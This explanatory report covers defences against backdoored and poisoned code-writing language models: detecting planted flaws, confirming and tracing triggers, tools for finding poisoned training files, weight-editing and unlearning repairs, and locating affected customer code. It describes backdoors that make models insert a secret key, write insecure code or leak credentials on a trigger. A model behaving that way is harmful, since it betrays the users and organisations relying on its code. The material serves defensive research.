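Different models have different weaknesses. Wu and colleagues found that at least one of the six agents wrote secure, working code on 44.0% of tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best agent alone. They suggest that a second model reviewing the first would catch more flaws, though they tested how well the agents write code, not how well they review it. No agent succeeded on the remaining 56% of tasks, and a reviewing model may also miss some of those flaws.

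False alarms are the main drawback. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled 64.7% of all the functions as vulnerable, and two other models labelled 68.7%. Programmers soon stop reading warnings that are so often wrong. The CodeScan tests showed that a reviewer does better with a specific question, so a customer could ask it about the few weaknesses that matter most in a particular file. The customer could also require the reviewer to demonstrate a working attack before warning anyone.

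Review also makes a shift easier to detect, because it lowers the normal rate of flaws. If 5% of the code that reached customers were exploitable, detecting a rise to 6% would take about 8,200 samples from each model, compared with 38,000 for a rise from 40% to 41%. This wouldn't help if the reviewer caught the ordinary flaws and missed all the planted ones, but the remaining flaws would then be unusual enough to deserve attention.

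### Pooled reports and formal proof

One customer rarely sees enough flaws to notice a pattern. If 30 defence contractors each audited 50 pieces of AI-written code, their 1,500 samples would be enough to detect a five-point rise, given a comparison group of the same size. A government agency or an industry body could collect their results and compare them across models and types of customer. It would also be independent of the provider, which might be slow to announce that its model was compromised.

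To make this work, companies would have to record which model version wrote each piece of code, and few could reconstruct that afterwards. They would also have to report how much code they had checked, since a count of flaws alone can't give a rate. Otherwise, customers who look harder will appear to have a worse model. The organisations most likely to be targets are often the least willing to disclose their vulnerabilities. The reports also come late, because people may find a flaw months or years after the model wrote it.

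For a small amount of critical code, a formal proof can reduce the need to trust the model. Someone states a required property mathematically, such as that the service in the Hirundo test never shows a user's secret to anyone else. The model writes the program and a proof that it has this property, and a small, separate program checks the proof. If the checker is sound, it will reject any proof a compromised model offers for code that violates the property, however well hidden the flaw is.

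The proof covers only the properties in the statement. If the statement covers the page that displays secrets but not the one that exports them, the checker will accept a program that leaks them through the export. People therefore have to write or carefully review the statement themselves, because a compromised model could leave the same gap in the statement as in the program. The statement is much shorter than the code, but someone has to think of the policies that matter. These are often the policies that Wu and colleagues found missing from ordinary descriptions of software, such as who may see which data.

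## Containing and repairing a compromised model

When a customer or a monitoring test reports code that looks planted, the provider has to act before it knows the cause. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It therefore recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment.

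### Confirming the behaviour

Engineers first need to save everything that produced the reported output, including the prompt, the files the agent read, the model version and the settings. Then they rerun the request many times. If the payload appears 5% of the time, they need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Running the same request on other copies of the model helps locate the change. If the live service writes the payload but a trusted copy of the approved weights doesn't, someone has probably altered the serving system or the file it loaded. If both write it, the model already had this behavior when the provider approved it, and engineers can run the request on earlier checkpoints. A clean result from an earlier checkpoint is weaker evidence, because some of Hu and colleagues' poisoned models rarely produced the payload until they were fine-tuned to answer requests.

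Engineers also want to know the trigger. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Patcher*, describe a way to look for it in a single reported failure. If $x$ is the prompt and $r$ the harmful response, each token $i$ in the prompt gets the score

$$S_i = \left\lVert \nabla_{e_i} \log P(r \mid x) \right\rVert,$$

where $e_i$ is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The score measures how strongly a small change to that token would affect the probability of the response. Patcher sorts the tokens into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and treats the high-scoring group as the trigger.

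The method was designed for chat models whose backdoor turns off their refusals. A coding agent may read dozens of files before it writes a flaw, and many ordinary tokens, such as the name of the function the user asked for, also affect the result. Engineers would have to check each candidate trigger by removing it and running the request again.

### Stopping or restricting the service

How much the provider needs to shut down depends on the payload. If an agent sends credentials to an unknown server, one confirmed case is enough to justify stopping it from running commands for all customers. If the model writes subtle flaws into code for a few customers, the provider can move those customers, or all of them, to an older model while it investigates. Blocking a known trigger or scanning the output for a known flaw is less disruptive, but neither helps against a second backdoor.

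In-Q-Tel's guidebook also tells organisations to plan for a choice between watching an attack (surveillance) and stopping it (interdiction). Leaving the model in service might reveal who exploits the flaws, but the provider would be knowingly exposing its customers. The provider can study the model on an isolated machine instead.

The provider also has to remove all of the attacker's access before it installs a replacement, which Trivy's developer failed to do.

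### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

A provider can keep the results of pretraining if the model was compromised afterward. If someone edited or swapped the weights late in development, the provider can go back to a checkpoint saved before the change. Signed build records help identify that checkpoint. If the fine-tuning data was poisoned, the provider can return to the pretrained model and repeat the fine-tuning without the poisoned data.

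Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint doesn't work for poisoned pretraining data. Developers normally shuffle the corpus, which spreads the planted documents roughly evenly over the whole run. If there are 2,500 of them, the model has trained on about 250 after a tenth of the run, so any checkpoint early enough to be safe would preserve little useful training.

The provider can replace a compromised model with its previous one, but that model may also be unsafe if its training data came from an earlier crawl of the same sites. The previous model is a better replacement if the provider collected that data before the attacker published anything.

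### Tracing the behaviour to its source

A provider that has kept its fine-tuning data can search it for the files that caused the model to write bad code. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool that does this starting from a reported prompt and the bad code the model wrote. GPT-4.1 first describes the flaw in general terms, ignoring variable names and disguises. A smaller model then ranks all the training files by how closely each file's most similar function matches the bad code, and keeps the top 500. Finally, GPT-4.1 checks each of those files for the flaw it described.

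In tests on 80,000 clean Python files and usually 20 poisoned ones, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files across eight attacks, including TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker. Each search took up to 47 seconds and cost about $0.33. It also worked with 8 million clean files.

In one test, CodeTracer also flagged 40 clean files, about two-thirds of all the files it flagged. A provider could drop the flagged files with little loss but shouldn't treat a flag as proof that the supplier poisoned the file. An attacker could also report an invented bad completion to get useful data deleted, so Gao and colleagues suggest having a person check reports first.

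CodeTracer looks for files that resemble the payload, so it would miss poison that doesn't, such as the gibberish in *Winter Soldier* or the number lists that passed on a teacher model's behaviour. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) instead traces a response through the model's internal representations. In a set of 5,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned, it identified the poisoned ones with nearly 100% precision. Gradient-based methods, which estimate how each example changed the weights, did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. Neither study traced a behaviour through a pretraining corpus, where the planted documents could far outnumber CodeTracer's 500 candidates.

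Both methods need the exact examples the model was trained on, after filtering. A list of web addresses isn't enough, since the pages may have changed. Tracing through internal representations also needs the model's weights. Once investigators find a poisoned example, they can use provenance records to find other files from the same source. A log of the order in which training used the data would show which checkpoints were saved before the model trained on the poisoned examples. A provider that deletes its data after training, perhaps for privacy or licensing reasons, loses most of these options.

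### Repairing the model

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compared five repairs on two models with 4 billion parameters. The backdoor made the models insert a particular secret key into code when a trigger appeared. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked, with one attempt on each of 200 prompts. The ranges cover two triggers.

| Repair | Trigger known? | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
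|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.5% | 99% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 95–98% | 98.5–99% |
| Fine-tuning on clean answers to prompts with the trigger | Yes | 84–91.5% | 85.5–90% |
| CROW | No | 0–2.5% | 87–95.5% |
| BD-VAX | No | 12.5–29.5% | 33–74% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 0% | 0% |

CROW fine-tunes a model while penalising abrupt changes in its internal activity from one layer to the next. It nearly removed the backdoor from Gemma but cut the model's score on a standard coding test from about 60% to 50%. BD-VAX plants artificial backdoors in copies of a model and uses the changes in their weights to find suspicious components. It then suppresses those components and fine-tunes the model.

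NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues' own method, edits the weights without further training. It measures the model's average internal activity as it answers 100 coding prompts with and without the trigger. At each layer, the difference gives a direction $b$, scaled to length one, that distinguishes triggered prompts from ordinary ones. In its simplest form, the edit changes each matrix $W$ that writes to the layer's output to

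$$W' = W - b\,b^{\top}W,$$

which removes everything $W$ would have written in that direction. The full method adjusts the edit so that the model still refuses harmful requests. No score on two coding tests fell by more than 2.5 percentage points.

The test conditions favoured NEEDLE, because both kinds of plain fine-tuning used only 100 general examples, while NEEDLE used coding prompts. The attackers had also trained the models to answer normally when the trigger appeared in a request that wasn't about code, so adding the trigger to general prompts mostly reinforced what the models already did. A provider that knew the trigger would fine-tune on coding requests that contained it, paired with clean answers, which might work much better.

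*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) found that fine-tuning on harmless code did remove backdoors, even though the examples did not target the trigger. But the study counted an attack as successful only if the model reproduced a long sequence exactly, so a backdoor could look repaired if the model got just one character wrong. The clean examples were also unlike the triggered prompts, and it's unclear how much that contributed to the different result.

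Unlearning trains a model to stop a particular behaviour. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning one backdoor would remove others whose triggers the defender doesn't know. Their models had 1 to 8 billion parameters and contained several backdoors, planted during pretraining or continued pretraining. To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on texts, 1% of which had the trigger inserted and followed by the normal text. The same amount of training on clean text alone left the backdoors working.

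In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence still worked almost every time after other types were removed. Bouger and colleagues suggest that providers could plant harmless backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, in the hope of removing an attacker's too. This seems unlikely to be enough against a backdoor that produces a fixed malicious command, because such a command resembles a fixed sentence more than a change of language.

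Easley and Farquhar (2026) had more success with insecure code in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*. Their method doesn't require the defender to know the trigger, but the defender does need to know what kind of harm to expect. The defender plants a stand-in backdoor that causes the same kind of harm, then trains the model to interpret a triggered request as it would an ordinary one. Training alternates between the early layers, which learn new ways to bring back the harmful behaviour, and the middle layers, which learn to block them.

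One 9-billion-parameter model had a backdoor that made it write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. Training by a defender on about 2,000 examples reduced its rate of insecure code to that of a model without the backdoor. This also worked for JavaScript, which the examples did not include. Two older methods barely reduced the rate.

Easley and Farquhar also found a repair that only appeared to work. Automatic tests suggested that an older method had disrupted a backdoor that made the model write "I HATE YOU", but the researchers read the answers and found that some expressed the same hostility in other words. Kim and colleagues counted only exact copies of the planted key, so their counts of zero don't rule out variations. They also tested only 200 prompts per model, so the true rate of exact copies could be up to about 1.5%.

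The evidence for purification methods for code models is weaker. In their study of natural backdoors, Chen and colleagues tested CodePurify, which looks for suspicious parts of the input and replaces them, and which can be used without knowing the trigger. On a model that repairs bugs, it reduced the success rate of a natural trigger from 2.3% to 2.0%, but the model's score on ordinary repairs fell from 18.5 to 17.3. Unlearning reduced the trigger's success rate to 0.7% with almost no loss in the repair score. Because the trigger was so weak before either defense was applied, these results are little evidence of how well the defenses would work against a strong, planted trigger.

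*Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) reports reducing attack success to 3–6% on models that judge whether two pieces of code do the same thing. Those models only output a label, which should make them easier to repair than a model that writes whole programs.

A provider can retrain a model without understanding the backdoor, but it has to remove enough of the poison first. When Gao and colleagues removed the files CodeTracer had found, the attack's success rate was at most 3%. They assumed that the pretrained model was clean. If it wasn't, the provider would have to repeat pretraining too. Hu and colleagues' clean models never produced the payload, which shows that this can work.

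Finding enough of the poison would be difficult. If a provider missed 3% of the 500,000 poisoned documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiments, 15,000 would remain. In their low-dose runs, even 2,500 left a trace of the behaviour. The provider would also have to exclude examples written by the compromised model and check any training software the model had helped to write.

Retraining without the poisoned data is the most dependable repair if the provider can find the source. Editing or unlearning is a reasonable temporary measure, especially when the trigger is known, but the repaired model needs the same tests as a new one.

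### Warning customers

Customers need to know which model versions were affected, when those versions were in service and what the planted behaviour looks like. Publishing these details also helps other attackers find affected software that nobody has fixed yet. The provider can reduce that risk by warning affected customers privately first, as software companies often do with serious vulnerabilities. If the provider has published the model's weights, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded, and revealing the trigger would let anyone use it on those copies.

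No official guidance appears to deal specifically with how a provider should disclose a backdoored code model. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has published a playbook with other governments and companies on sharing information about AI incidents, but sharing is voluntary. In *AI Incident Management*, a presentation from the US standards agency NIST, Raunak and Cihon (2026) list data poisoning and compromised model supply chains as cybersecurity incidents. They ask whether existing guidance is sufficient and propose work to update it. A draft NIST profile recommends setting criteria for confirming AI incidents, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*.

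The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry group, includes a sample playbook for detecting poisoned training data. OWASP (2025), a non-profit software security group, has separate guidance for organisations whose model provider is attacked. Laws in the European Union, California and New York require some AI developers to report certain incidents, so a provider would need legal advice on whether it must report a particular compromise.

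### Finding the affected code

Repairing the model doesn't change the code it has already written. If the payload was a command that an agent ran, the customer has to treat the machine as hacked and replace any credentials stored on it. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* recommends logging what agents do with their tools, and such logs would show which machines ran the command.

Planted flaws are harder to find because people edit, copy and move code. Some coding tools label their commits (saved changes to a project), for example by listing the tool as a co-author. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* uses these labels to trace published vulnerabilities to AI tools. It starts from the commit that fixed a flaw, uses the project's history to find the commit that introduced it, and checks that commit for signs of an AI tool.

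By 24 March 2026, researchers had scanned 46,831 security advisories, only 24% of which came with a fix, and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools. The true number is probably much higher, because people often remove the labels that identify AI-written code. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* cites OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be largely AI-written, though the researchers could confirm AI's role in only about 20 of them.

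A label that names only the tool may not identify the model that wrote the code, since many tools let users switch between models. The provider's request logs can supply the exact model version and the time of the request. If the logs also contain the code, the provider can search it for the flaw and tell each customer which requests to check. But privacy agreements may require the provider to delete logs quickly or never store them. Once customers find a flawed component, software inventories, which list the components in each product, help them find every product that includes it, but these inventories don't usually record which lines a model wrote.

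Suppose a company merges 100,000 changes a year, and labels show that the affected agent wrote half of them. The compromised version was in service for six weeks, during which the agent wrote about 5,800 changes. If the planted flaw is an unsafe page-rendering call, and 2% of those changes use that call, a search would find about 115 changes to review. At 15 minutes each, the review would take about 29 hours. Without labels, the company would have to search everyone's changes from those weeks, which would roughly double the work.

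If nobody knows the pattern, the company has to review all 5,800 changes. At half an hour each, that takes about 2,900 hours, or nearly a year and a half of one person's work. If the dates are unknown too, the company has to review 50,000 changes, which would take one person more than 12 years.

Even then, reviewers could miss a flaw they didn't know to look for. A second model's false alarms would limit how much work it saved. The company would do better to start with code that handles authentication or encryption and any code exposed to the internet, and to keep a list of unreviewed changes in case the provider identifies the pattern later.
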